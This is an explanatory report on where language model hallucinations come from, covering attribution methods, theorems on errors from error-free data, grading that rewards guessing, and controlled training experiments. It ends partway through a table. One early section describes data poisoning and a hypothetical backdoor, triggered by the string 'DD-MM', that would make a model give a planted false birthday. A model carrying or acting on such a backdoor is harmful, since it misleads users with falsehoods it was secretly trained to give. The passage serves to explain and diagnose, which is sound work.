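# Whether language model hallucinations can be traced to backdoors or training data, and why outputs are hard to attribute

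## What it means to trace a false answer to its cause

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a large language model presents as fact. Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and they generate text in reply to a text input called a prompt. When a reply is false, people often ask where the falsehood came from. Somebody may have planted it, the model may have learned it from a mistaken web page, or it may have no particular source.

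A small example shows most of the difficulties. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI. In the May 2025 test, they asked for only the day and month, and only if the model knew them. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Abstention, which means answering "I don't know" instead of guessing, would have been a correct response, and the prompt allowed it.

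### How the model came to produce a date

Developers make a model of this kind in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they collect a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After enough repetitions, the result is a base model, which has learned only to predict text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on a related model, describes the pretraining text as ordinary web pages and e-books.

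Post-training, the second stage, turns the base model into an assistant. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example questions with good answers. It also usually includes reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates the model's own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Post-training for DeepSeek's V3 used about 5,000 of the model's 2.788 million hours of processor time. It drew on the outputs of a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning, and R1's training reused some of V3's fine-tuning data. So even a complete list of the web pages and books would not cover everything that shaped V3's answers.

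When a user sends a prompt, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the steps:

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here each w is a token, and the bar means "given the tokens before it", including those in the prompt. Choosing each token is called sampling. Software usually does not choose the most probable token every time, and a setting called temperature controls how likely it is to choose a less probable one. The same prompt can therefore produce three different dates.

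If the model had no information about Kalai and spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, each attempt would have a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and three attempts would all miss about 99.2% of the time. The real distribution was surely not even. For example, the first of January is a common placeholder in web forms and databases, so a model that has learned from web pages might favour it. This is a guess, and three outputs are far too few to test it.

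The placeholder idea is an example of a training feature, a property of the training data or procedure that affects what the model does. Another is how often a fact appears in the data. Einstein's birthday is on many pages, but a private person's may appear only once, perhaps in an obituary, which makes it a singleton fact. A third is whether training or testing rewarded guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a mistake or an "I don't know", a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, and abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues argue that most of the tests developers care about are scored this way. They also prove, under stated assumptions, that pretraining on error-free text would still lead to false statements. Their proof depends on calibration, the agreement between the probabilities a model assigns and how often the corresponding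 outcomes occur. For example, it rains on about 30% of the days for which a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

### What counts as a hallucination

The birthday answers contradict facts about the world, and researchers often call such hallucinations extrinsic. They call hallucinations that contradict the prompt intrinsic. For example, when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in ten trials, although the word in the question has only one. This is probably partly because the model receives words as tokens, which are chunks of text rather than single letters, and this makes letters hard to count.

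Some researchers count a statement as a hallucination only if nothing in the training data or the prompt supports it. That excludes cases where a model repeats a mistake from a web page, so by definition no hallucination can have a source document. This report uses a wider definition, a plausible falsehood presented as fact, which leaves the question of origin open.

### A planted falsehood, a copied error and a guess

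Considered alone, the answer "3 July" could be the result of data poisoning, which means adding material to training data to change what a model later does. Someone could have put up pages giving 3 July as Kalai's birthday before DeepSeek collected its text. A more elaborate attack could have used a backdoor, a behaviour deliberately trained into a model so that it appears only in response to a trigger, a hidden condition such as a particular word, phrase or situation. A model with such a backdoor might give Kalai's true birthday to nearly everyone and 3 July to anyone whose prompt contains the string "DD-MM", which this prompt did. Poisoning does not require a trigger, and without one, every user would get the false date. Nothing in the published account suggests that anyone did either of these things to DeepSeek-V3.

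A language model can repeat an error from a source without any attacker being involved. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, which puts a machine-written summary above search results, presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, uses the case to illustrate how flawed source material leads to false output. The error came from an identifiable document, but that document may not have been in the training data, because a search product can fetch a page and place its text in the prompt.

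The date may also be a guess, produced by sampling even though the model has no usable record of the correct one. In all of these cases, the model would output the same date in the same confident tone.

Asking the model again helps somewhat to identify the cause. A planted or well-learned date should recur, so three different dates in three attempts suggest guessing. They do not prove it, because a copied error might have only part of the probability and so not appear every time. Comparing several models also helps. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the work, opens with a different question, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered with a statistical term, Claude with an investment fund and DeepSeek with "Perfect Guard Group Buy". One correct reading is Production Guild of Great Britain.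 A single bad document that all three models had learned would not easily explain three unrelated inventions.

A false answer that a model keeps giving may be planted, copied from training data, or a guess that the model makes consistently, so repetition alone does not show where it came from. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", a model answered two or three every time, although the word has one and it seems unlikely that any document says otherwise.

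### Four meanings of "where did this come from?"

Attribution means identifying what caused an output, such as documents, training steps, parts of the model or words in the prompt, and how much each contributed. Researchers also use the word for finding a source that supports an output, whether or not that source helped cause it. The question about Kalai's birthday can therefore mean at least four things.

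A training document supports an output if it states the same thing, whether or not it affected the output. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls finding such documents corroborative attribution, and also allows sources from outside the training data. Its framework pairs a stretch of output with a candidate source, scores the pair, and keeps every pair above a cutoff. If the score measured word-for-word matches on "03-07", the framework would return an enormous number of pages, nearly all unrelated to Kalai. A more useful score would measure whether a person reading the page would find that it supports the claim that his birthday is 3 July. If the model guessed the date, there may be no such page anywhere.

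**Which training data changed its probability?** This is a question about influence, that is, how much an output's probability would change if a training example were removed or added. For a training example s, a prompt x and an output y, it is the difference

p(y | x, trained with s) − p(y | x, trained without s)

The direct way to measure a document's effect on an answer is to train the model twice, with and without the document. DeepSeek put the cost of a single pretraining run at about $5.3 million, which makes this too expensive to do for every document, so researchers estimate the effect with methods such as influence functions. Worledge and colleagues warn that the examples these methods flag can have content unrelated to the output. That would not be surprising for the answer "3 July", since thousands of pages giving other people's birthdays may each have made the model slightly more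 likely to reply with a date, without mentioning Kalai.

Missing data can matter as much as data that is present. DeepSeek says in an undated description of its training methods that it removes personal information from its pretraining text as far as it can. If it did this for V3, it could have removed a page with the correct date, and nobody could detect the removal by searching the remaining documents.

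When the document that supports an output is also a training example that strongly influenced it, and the output repeats the text exactly, there is a good case that the model memorised it. Worledge and colleagues suggest this as a possible test. Memorisation is also a reason for caution about the statement in DeepSeek's description that its model stores no copies of the training data, because a model can reproduce some passages without keeping a file of stored pages.

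**Which internal process produced the false answer?** A model performs a long series of calculations to turn a prompt into a reply. Researchers search these calculations for internal features, which are patterns of activity that represent a concept or state, such as the language of the text or whether a name is familiar. If the false answer is a date, this analysis might show whether the model retrieved a stored date or produced one without having any stored. It would not by itself show who put a stored date there.

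The usual way to find which part of a prompt led to a false answer is to change some words and run it again. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* divides hallucinations into those that come from vague or misleading prompts and those that come from the model itself. Shao prefers to say that the user and system can produce the error together. The prompt asking for Kalai's birthday doesn't fit the first category well, because it was clear and let the model decline to answer. But it still shaped the error, since Kalai's name, the request for a birthday and the required format together ruled out a safe answer such as "some time in autumn".

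Outsiders can investigate some of these questions more easily than others. DeepSeek releases its models' parameters and the code to run them, so anyone with enough hardware can study the internal calculations and vary the prompt. It does not list the training text among its releases, so outsiders can investigate both questions about V3's documents only indirectly.

### Whether every false answer needs a cause of its own

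Many people criticize the word "hallucination", partly for what it implies about causes. In the Scientific American opinion article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater contrast chatbots with Macbeth, who sees a dagger that is not there. Macbeth's eyesight normally shows him the world accurately, and it has failed. They argue that a chatbot produces humanlike text without any check on whether it is true, so nothing comparable has failed when it gives a false answer. They prefer the term "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which means speaking without caring whether what you say is true. They apply the term to a chatbot's true statements as well.

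A writer on the blog of Scott Logic, a software consultancy, argues that calling hallucination a malfunction implies an abnormal condition behind each case. A picture falls off its hook because something was wrong with the nail, the string or the hanging, but a die can come up six several times running without anything being wrong with it. The writer thinks false answers are like the die rolls. They often disappear when someone trivially rewords the prompt or runs it again, and the model predicts plausible text whether the answer is true or false, so true and false answers are "causally indistinguishable". The writer objects to "confabulation", a popular alternative, because it also implies an abnormal cause, since people confabulate because of a head injury or an illness.

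This seems largely right for the birthday. There is probably no fault that explains why the second attempt gave 15 June. But the writer also concludes that research into the causes of hallucination is "wholly in vain", which does not follow. The frequency of errors can have a good explanation even when a particular wrong date has none beyond chance in sampling. Unlike the odds of a fair die, a model's odds vary in ways that people can study. Models rarely get country capitals wrong but do much worse on obscure birthdays. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research in which activity inside a model helped to predict whether its answer was accurate, so true and false answers can differ internally even though the same procedure generates both. Post-training can also make abstention more likely, which is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

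A backdoor is a change someone made to a model that produces an effect when a trigger is present. Removing the trigger should remove the effect. Whether a backdoor caused a given false answer is a factual question about the model's history, whatever the error is called.

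## Mathematical results on errors from error-free data

A base model trained on DeepSeek's training text would probably still invent birthdays even if nobody had tampered with the text and every page in it was correct. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, proved such a result for a simplified setting, and they later extended it with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang. Their proofs are relevant to tracing because they describe false answers that nobody planted and that don't come from an error in a source.

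### Why a good predictor makes things up

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, assume conditions that should make a model's task easy. The world does not change, each training document contains at most one fact, every such fact is true, and no prompt misleads the model. The facts are arbitrary, so a missing one cannot be inferred from the others. Their example is that a woman called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody could guess from what other people ate that day.

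New documents will keep describing lunches that are not in the training data, so a model that predicts text well has to give such descriptions some probability. When the model generates text, it will therefore sometimes describe lunches that are not in its training data. Nearly all of these descriptions will be false, because the lunches a person could have eaten far outnumber the ones she did eat.

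How often this happens depends on how much probability belongs to facts missing from the training data. Alan Turing found a way to estimate that probability, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is the fraction of items in a sample that appear exactly once. If one statement is removed at random from a large sample, the chance that the rest of the sample does not contain it is exactly the fraction of statements that appear once. The removed statement stands in for the next one to arrive, so if 20% of the sample consists of statements that appear once, about 20% of new statements should be ones the sample lacks.

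Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

hallucination rate ≥ singleton fraction − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The third term is tiny when falsehoods greatly outnumber facts, and the last shrinks as the data grows. If half of all posts about lunches describe a lunch that no other post mentions, a calibrated model should make up about half of the lunches it reports.

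Kalai and Vempala show that this bound can't be made much stronger in general. They describe an algorithm that memorises every fact in the training data and spreads the rest of its probability evenly over unseen statements. The algorithm would be useless as a language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and its hallucination rate is no higher than the singleton fraction.

The simplest bound also assumes that, after training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This assumption fails for people who eat the same lunch every day, since a model could learn the habit and make fewer mistakes. A relaxed version of the theorem allows for some differences in likelihood.

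### From writing an answer to checking one

The 2024 theorem left out prompts and abstention, which both matter for a question like the one about Kalai's birthday, but the later work includes them. Its main idea is that generating valid text is at least as hard as deciding whether a given text is valid.

Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for the number in each. "I don't know" counts as valid. They then imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts, sampled from the same distribution as the training data, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can be used to classify these items. A text is labeled "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise. The threshold 1/|E| is the probability each error would have if a model spread all its probability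 evenly over the errors.

Let err_iiv be the model's rate of wrong answers on this is-it-valid test, and err the probability that it generates an error. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof treats the two ways of failing the test separately. In the first, the model gives an error a probability above 1/|E|, so the error passes as valid. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates this error at least twice as often as it appears in the test, which is where the factor of 2 comes from.

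In the second case, a valid text gets a probability of 1/|E| or less, and the test rejects it. Together, the valid texts at or below this threshold can take up at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability, because there are at most |V| of them. If the model gives all the texts at or below the threshold about as much total probability as they really have, the rest of that probability must fall on errors. The term δ, which allows for a mismatch, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total those texts really have.

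Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small. Suppose the texts above the threshold account for 50% of the source, but the model gives them 60%. Scaling their probabilities down slightly, and the others up, would improve the model's predictions. Pretraining minimises a loss, a number that is lower when predictions are better, and the slope of the loss with respect to this scaling is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss until such slopes are close to zero. The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, which is a weak assumption for a large neural network.

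A model can have a small δ even if it has learned little. One that gave every plausible text the same probability would have a δ of zero. Direct evidence about real models is limited. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, but it measured this on multiple-choice questions. Kalai and Vempala point out that this differs from calibration over the statements a model generates. Their own measure of that takes too much computation for many models. The newer δ is easier to check, because an auditor can compare how often training texts and generated texts exceed the threshold.

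For example, suppose a model is asked for the birthday of someone who does not appear in the training data. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose also that the training data always answers such questions with a date, and that the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so the test rejects them all. It therefore misclassifies only the correct dates, which makes err_iiv one half and δ zero. The bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the true rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

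The theorem allows a model that never invents birthdays, as long as it is badly calibrated. For example, a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would give all its probability to a reply that the data never contains, so δ would be 1 and the bound would fall below zero.

These results do not depend on generating text one word at a time. Kalai and Vempala point out that any set of probabilities over whole documents can also be written as next-token probabilities, so word-by-word generation is not a statistical cause of hallucination. People sometimes blame it because a model that has written "Adam Kalai was born on" then has to finish the sentence. Kalai and Vempala allow that it may cause errors in practice, because a real model can do only limited computation.

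### The singleton theorem, worked for birthdays

To turn the general bound into a number, Kalai and colleagues consider questions whose correct answers are random and unrelated to each other. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by the number of training examples, N. Their theorem holds for any learning algorithm, with at least 99% probability:

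err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays it is 364. With a singleton rate of 0.20 and 100 million training examples, the natural logarithm of N is 18.42 and its square root is 10,000, so

err ≥ 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ

A calibrated base model would get at least 18% of these birthday questions wrong. With one million examples, the same calculation gives a lower bound of about 0.08 − δ, and with 10,000 the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. Kalai and colleagues also give a calibrated algorithm whose error rate would be at most about 20% with 100 million examples, so the bound is close to the best possible.

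The singleton rate for birthdays is the number of people whose birthday appears exactly once, divided by the number of training examples rather than the number of people. Kalai and colleagues explain it by supposing that 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, which is easy to misread as 20% of people. If 80 examples give Einstein's birthday and 20 give the birthdays of 20 private people, the rate is 0.20, although 20 of the 21 people are singletons. The error rate is also weighted by how often each question comes up, so a model could have a low overall error rate and still be wrong about most of the obscure people anyone asks about.

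A model can still get the singleton facts right. The algorithm that nearly reaches the bound memorises every singleton and answers it correctly. The proof, which Kalai and colleagues give in the supplement to the *Nature* article, concerns questions that the training data never answers, such as the birthdays of people whose dates it doesn't include. Nothing in the data depends on those birthdays, so one can imagine choosing them at random after training. Whatever the model has learned, its is-it-valid test then does no better on those people than a coin toss. Singletons matter to the result only because Turing's estimate uses them to gauge how many such questions there are.

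Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data does not remove the problem. A calibrated model learns to abstain about as often as abstentions appear in the data, and it still has to guess when it answers an unseen question. Changing this behavior requires a different training objective or later training to abstain. Laboratory experiments have since tested the link between singletons and hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues say the results largely support it.

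### Errors that need another explanation

For widely repeated facts such as country capitals, the singleton rate is close to zero, so the theorem gives no useful bound. This is consistent with models' good record on these facts. The theorem also does not apply to facts that follow a rule. A model can learn to tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the two numbers compared, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for it to hallucinate on such comparisons.

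Invented references are harder to explain. Researchers want people to find their work, so even a paper that nobody cites may appear on its author's web page, in a CV and in several indexes. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, yet models became notorious for making them up. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else it must learn. A plain database built from the same training data would do better.

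The later paper attributes such errors to poor models and proves a bound for them too. Its example is the trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from only the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", a trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" in both cases. It must therefore be wrong half the time on average when choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", however much correct text it was trained on.

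DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" seems to be a failure of this type. Kalai and colleagues report in a 2025 preprint that DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and counted correctly. They assume that R1 and V3 had similar training data, and if so, missing data does not explain V3's mistake. The preprint also lists as causes of error questions unlike anything in training, problems too hard for any computer to solve in reasonable time, and mistakes copied from the data.

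Kalai and colleagues expect real training data, which contains errors, to produce more hallucination than their theorems require. This is plausible, but they do not prove it. Kalai and Vempala are more cautious about their own bound. They note that models might hallucinate less than it implies because real documents contain many facts each, or because the world differs from their idealised model in some other way.

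### How right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

The theorems apply to base models. Chat assistants also go through post-training, which could in principle teach them to abstain whenever they are unsure. Kalai and colleagues think the way developers measure progress has kept this from fully working.

Right-or-wrong scoring makes even a blind guess worth more than "I don't know", as the birthday example showed. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, which uses other models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer containing hallucinations might get 5 or 6.

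Penalties change the incentive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then pays only when the chance of being right is above t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 points from answering, so it should answer. At 60% it expects 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 and should abstain. A blind guess at a birthday would lose almost 3 points on average. (The preprint misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2.)

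Many human exams have used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, a format they call an open rubric in the *Nature* article. The article also includes an experiment, absent from the preprint, that tested four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In one condition, each model simply answered. In the other, it answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed.

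| Model | Correct, answering once | Correct, with the check | Wrong, answering once | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores by subtraction, so rounding may make them off by about a point. The check removed between a third and about two thirds of the wrong answers but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

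With an open rubric that stated a penalty, the check improved every model's score. Scores also improved when the rubric stated no penalty, but this is weaker evidence for the check. Those instructions told the models never to abstain, so the experimenters replaced the check by having the model pick the better of its two answers. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the question stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by refusing to answer anything.

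This is good evidence that accuracy scores penalise caution, but weaker evidence that the scores caused today's models to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, designs and training methods partly by these scores, which seems likely, but they did not train one model under each kind of scoring and compare the results. More knowledge would not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note in OpenAI's summary of the work that some questions have no available answer, so no model can reach 100% accuracy.

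### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. The preprint's counterexample is a program built from a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It would give the chemical symbol for gold, calculate 3 + 8, and reply "I don't know" to any question the database and calculator couldn't answer. It would never hallucinate, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because it would be very bad at predicting ordinary text.

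*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues for inevitability in a different way, using the theory of what computers can compute. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) restates that result in a slightly stronger form. For some assignment of acceptable answers to questions, every possible language model gives an unacceptable answer to infinitely many questions, whatever its design or training data.

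The method is a diagonal argument over numbered lists of all possible language models and all possible questions. The acceptable answers to question 1 are defined to exclude model 1's answer, those to question 2 to exclude the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Model 50 is then wrong on question 50 and every question after it. Only finitely many answers are excluded for each question, so some acceptable answer always remains.

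The argument is valid, but its set of acceptable answers is artificial and conflicts with how Kalai and colleagues define an error. If "I don't know" were acceptable for every question, a program that always said it would never be wrong, and the construction would fail. Much of the disagreement about whether hallucination is inevitable is over whether abstaining counts as a failure.

Suzuki and colleagues accept the theorem but doubt that it matters in practice, because an infinite set of questions can have a very small probability. For example, if someone picks 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with 1/4, 3 with 1/8 and so on, the chance of picking a number above 20 is about one in a million, even though there are infinitely many such numbers. They prove that the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily small if there is enough training data and all the answers in it are acceptable.

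Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a program that memorises question-and-answer pairs and returns an empty reply to anything it has not seen. Most questions are fairly short, so a large enough collection will contain nearly everything that people ask. For questions of up to 20 characters in a 27-character alphabet, their formula requires more than 10³⁰ examples, whereas DeepSeek-V3 trained on about 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens. They say they are not proposing a practical method. They argue that when hallucination causes trouble in practice, the explanation lies in the data or the algorithm, not in the diagonal argument.

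This result is consistent with the singleton theorem once we account for the amount of data. A collection that contains nearly every question many times has almost no singletons, so the theorem's lower bound on errors also shrinks towards zero. Suzuki and colleagues set aside Kalai and Vempala's result because they take it to be about training data that differs from the real world. This seems to be a misreading, since Kalai and Vempala draw both from the same distribution.

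Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) study models that learn a language from examples and then produce new sentences. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary in the preprint, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A model that only ever wrote "Einstein was born on 14 March" would make no mistakes but would be of little use. The database and calculator also avoid errors by limiting what they output.

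### What a predicted rate can say about one false answer

The singleton theorem shows that a model can give false answers even when every training document is true, so a false answer is not by itself evidence of a false document. In the theorem's setting, the model's errors concern people whose birthdays are missing from the data, so a search for a page with the wrong date would find nothing relevant.

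The errors cannot be attributed to the singleton documents either. The worked example has 20 million of them, and removing one obituary would change the singleton rate by less than one part in 100 million. It would also take away a birthday that the model might have given correctly.

The theorem assumes that the training data contains no planted pages, so it shows that false birthdays can arise without them but cannot rule out that someone planted a particular one. Suppose an auditor measured an error rate of 25% in a base model for which the theorem gave a minimum of 18%. The extra seven percentage points could come from a poor model, mistakes copied from web pages or poisoning, and the formula cannot distinguish between these causes. DeepSeek-V3 is harder to assess because it went through post-training, which can make δ large and the minimum meaningless. A bound on the average error rate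 also cannot identify the source of a single answer, such as DeepSeek-V3's answer of 3 July.

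## Experiments that control what a model is taught

Researchers who choose the training data can rule out some causes of hallucination that the theorems do not. They can exclude false statements, control how often each fact appears, or train two models on different data and compare their answers.

### How often a fact appears

Nobody has a list of all the facts in text collected from the web. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) estimated how often a fact appears by counting the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the researchers counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The counts are rough. When the researchers read one such document for each of 300 trivia questions, only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the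 question.

BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when its training data held about ten documents relevant to the question, and more than 55% when it held about 10,000. Question difficulty does not seem to explain the gap, because on another set of questions, human annotators who could read the background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents.

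To test whether the documents themselves mattered, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the collection, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. The deletion made little difference on questions that had few, which both models answered badly. The new model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may account for part of the drop.

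Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the singleton theorem by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it, and trained each model on 10,000 IMDb film records listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. All the records counted as true, but some were repeated more than others. As the share of singletons rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records in the models' output rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, and the theorem allows a miscalibrated model to produce false records at a rate below the singleton share.

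This shows that how often facts appear in the data affects the error rate. It is weaker evidence about singletons in particular, because the method changes the whole pattern of repetition. When there are few singletons, a small number of records make up most of the data, so a model has less to learn and can mostly generate those common records.

Miao and Kearns also made models miscalibrated on purpose, by repeating some of the true examples. They fine-tuned T5-Small, a small Google model, on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. Miao and Kearns think repetition helps because the model generates well-learned facts more often and uncertain ones less often, which would not help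 a user who asks about somebody obscure.

### Facts a model has seen and still gets wrong

A model can also get a fact wrong even when its training data states it correctly. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, measured how often this happens, using a Google database that stores facts as a subject, a relation and an object. They trained models of 3.15 million to 1.61 billion parameters from scratch on only these facts. They then gave a model a subject and a relation, and counted its answer as a hallucination if the training data did not contain that answer for the pair, so a wrong answer could not be a copy of a fact in the data.

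Even on the smallest dataset, with about 6.5 million facts, the largest and longest-trained model was wrong about roughly 5% of the facts it had seen. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picked the most probable token, reduced this to about 1.5%. But many questions, such as who wrote a paper, had several right answers, and the model gave fewer of them at zero temperature.

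To get the error rate down to even 5%, the models needed at least 20 passes through the data, where developers commonly make one or a few, and about ten times as many parameters as a standard rule recommends for that amount of data. With the model size and number of passes fixed, adding more facts raised the error rate. Long training also eventually made the models worse on facts they had not seen, and no model got below 50% errors on those facts.

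These results fit Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that models invent references because they lack the capacity to store so many titles. They also mean that finding the correct answer in a model's training data does not show that the model could recall it. Hron and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary text is probably easier to learn from than this database, because it repeats many facts in different words. Their figures are therefore not reliable estimates for commercial models.

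### Confident answers about strangers

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues tracked how errors developed during training. They trained their main model, which had 44 million parameters, on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. For each person, they kept some sentence patterns out of training and tested the model on those, so it could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

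The model first learned how common each attribute was, for example how many people had studied statistics. Its performance then stayed flat for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. It learned facts about individuals only after this plateau.

The researchers also tested it on 16,000 people who were not in the training data. The best it could do for them was to predict each attribute according to how common it was, and its loss showed whether it did so. Suppose there are 100 equally common subjects that a person might have studied. A model that gives each one a probability of 1% has an average loss of −ln(0.01), or 4.61. If it instead puts 90% on one subject for no good reason and divides the other 10% among the remaining 99, its average loss is

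0.01 × (−ln 0.9) + 0.99 × (−ln(0.1/99)) ≈ 6.83

A loss above 4.61 is therefore a sign that the model is guessing confidently. In the experiment, the loss for strangers rose above the corresponding level around the time the model began to learn facts about the people in its data.

The model would have been wrong about most strangers before this too, because guessing by how common an answer is rarely gives the right one, but now it favoured particular wrong answers. Nobody had planted those answers, and no document gave them, since these people appeared in no document. Ordinary training can therefore produce confident, repeatable false answers. The model was on average less confident about strangers than about people it had seen, so its confidence gives some information about which answers are guesses.

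### Teaching a finished model new facts

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Further training on people it had already seen did not cause this collapse.

The same thing could happen when developers turn a base model into an assistant, because the example answers may contain facts that the base model never learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using real facts and PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They asked the model each question 170 times with varying prompts and settings, and classed a fact as unknown if it never gave the right answer. One unknown fact was that a place called Benedict is in Hubbard County. They then fine-tuned the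 model on question-and-answer sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other facts.

The model learned the unknown facts slowly. They did almost no harm if training stopped after 5 to 10 passes, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked. After 50 passes, the model had learned them all, and the harm was clear. When every training example was an unknown fact, accuracy on questions the base model had reliably answered fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end. A model trained for just as long on well-known facts scored 98.4% on these questions.

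Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a fitted equation:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K and U are the fractions of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. Learning unknown facts that make up a tenth of the set would lower accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. The effect spread to kinds of question absent from the fine-tuning data, so training on where places are could worsen answers about who founded a company.

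They also tried replacing the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". The table shows the results for a training set of half known and half unknown questions. The shares of all questions are calculated from the published accuracy and the percentage of questions answered.

| Training answers for unknown facts | Passes | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 5–10 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
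| The true answer | 50 | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 5–10 | 36% | 22% | 41% |
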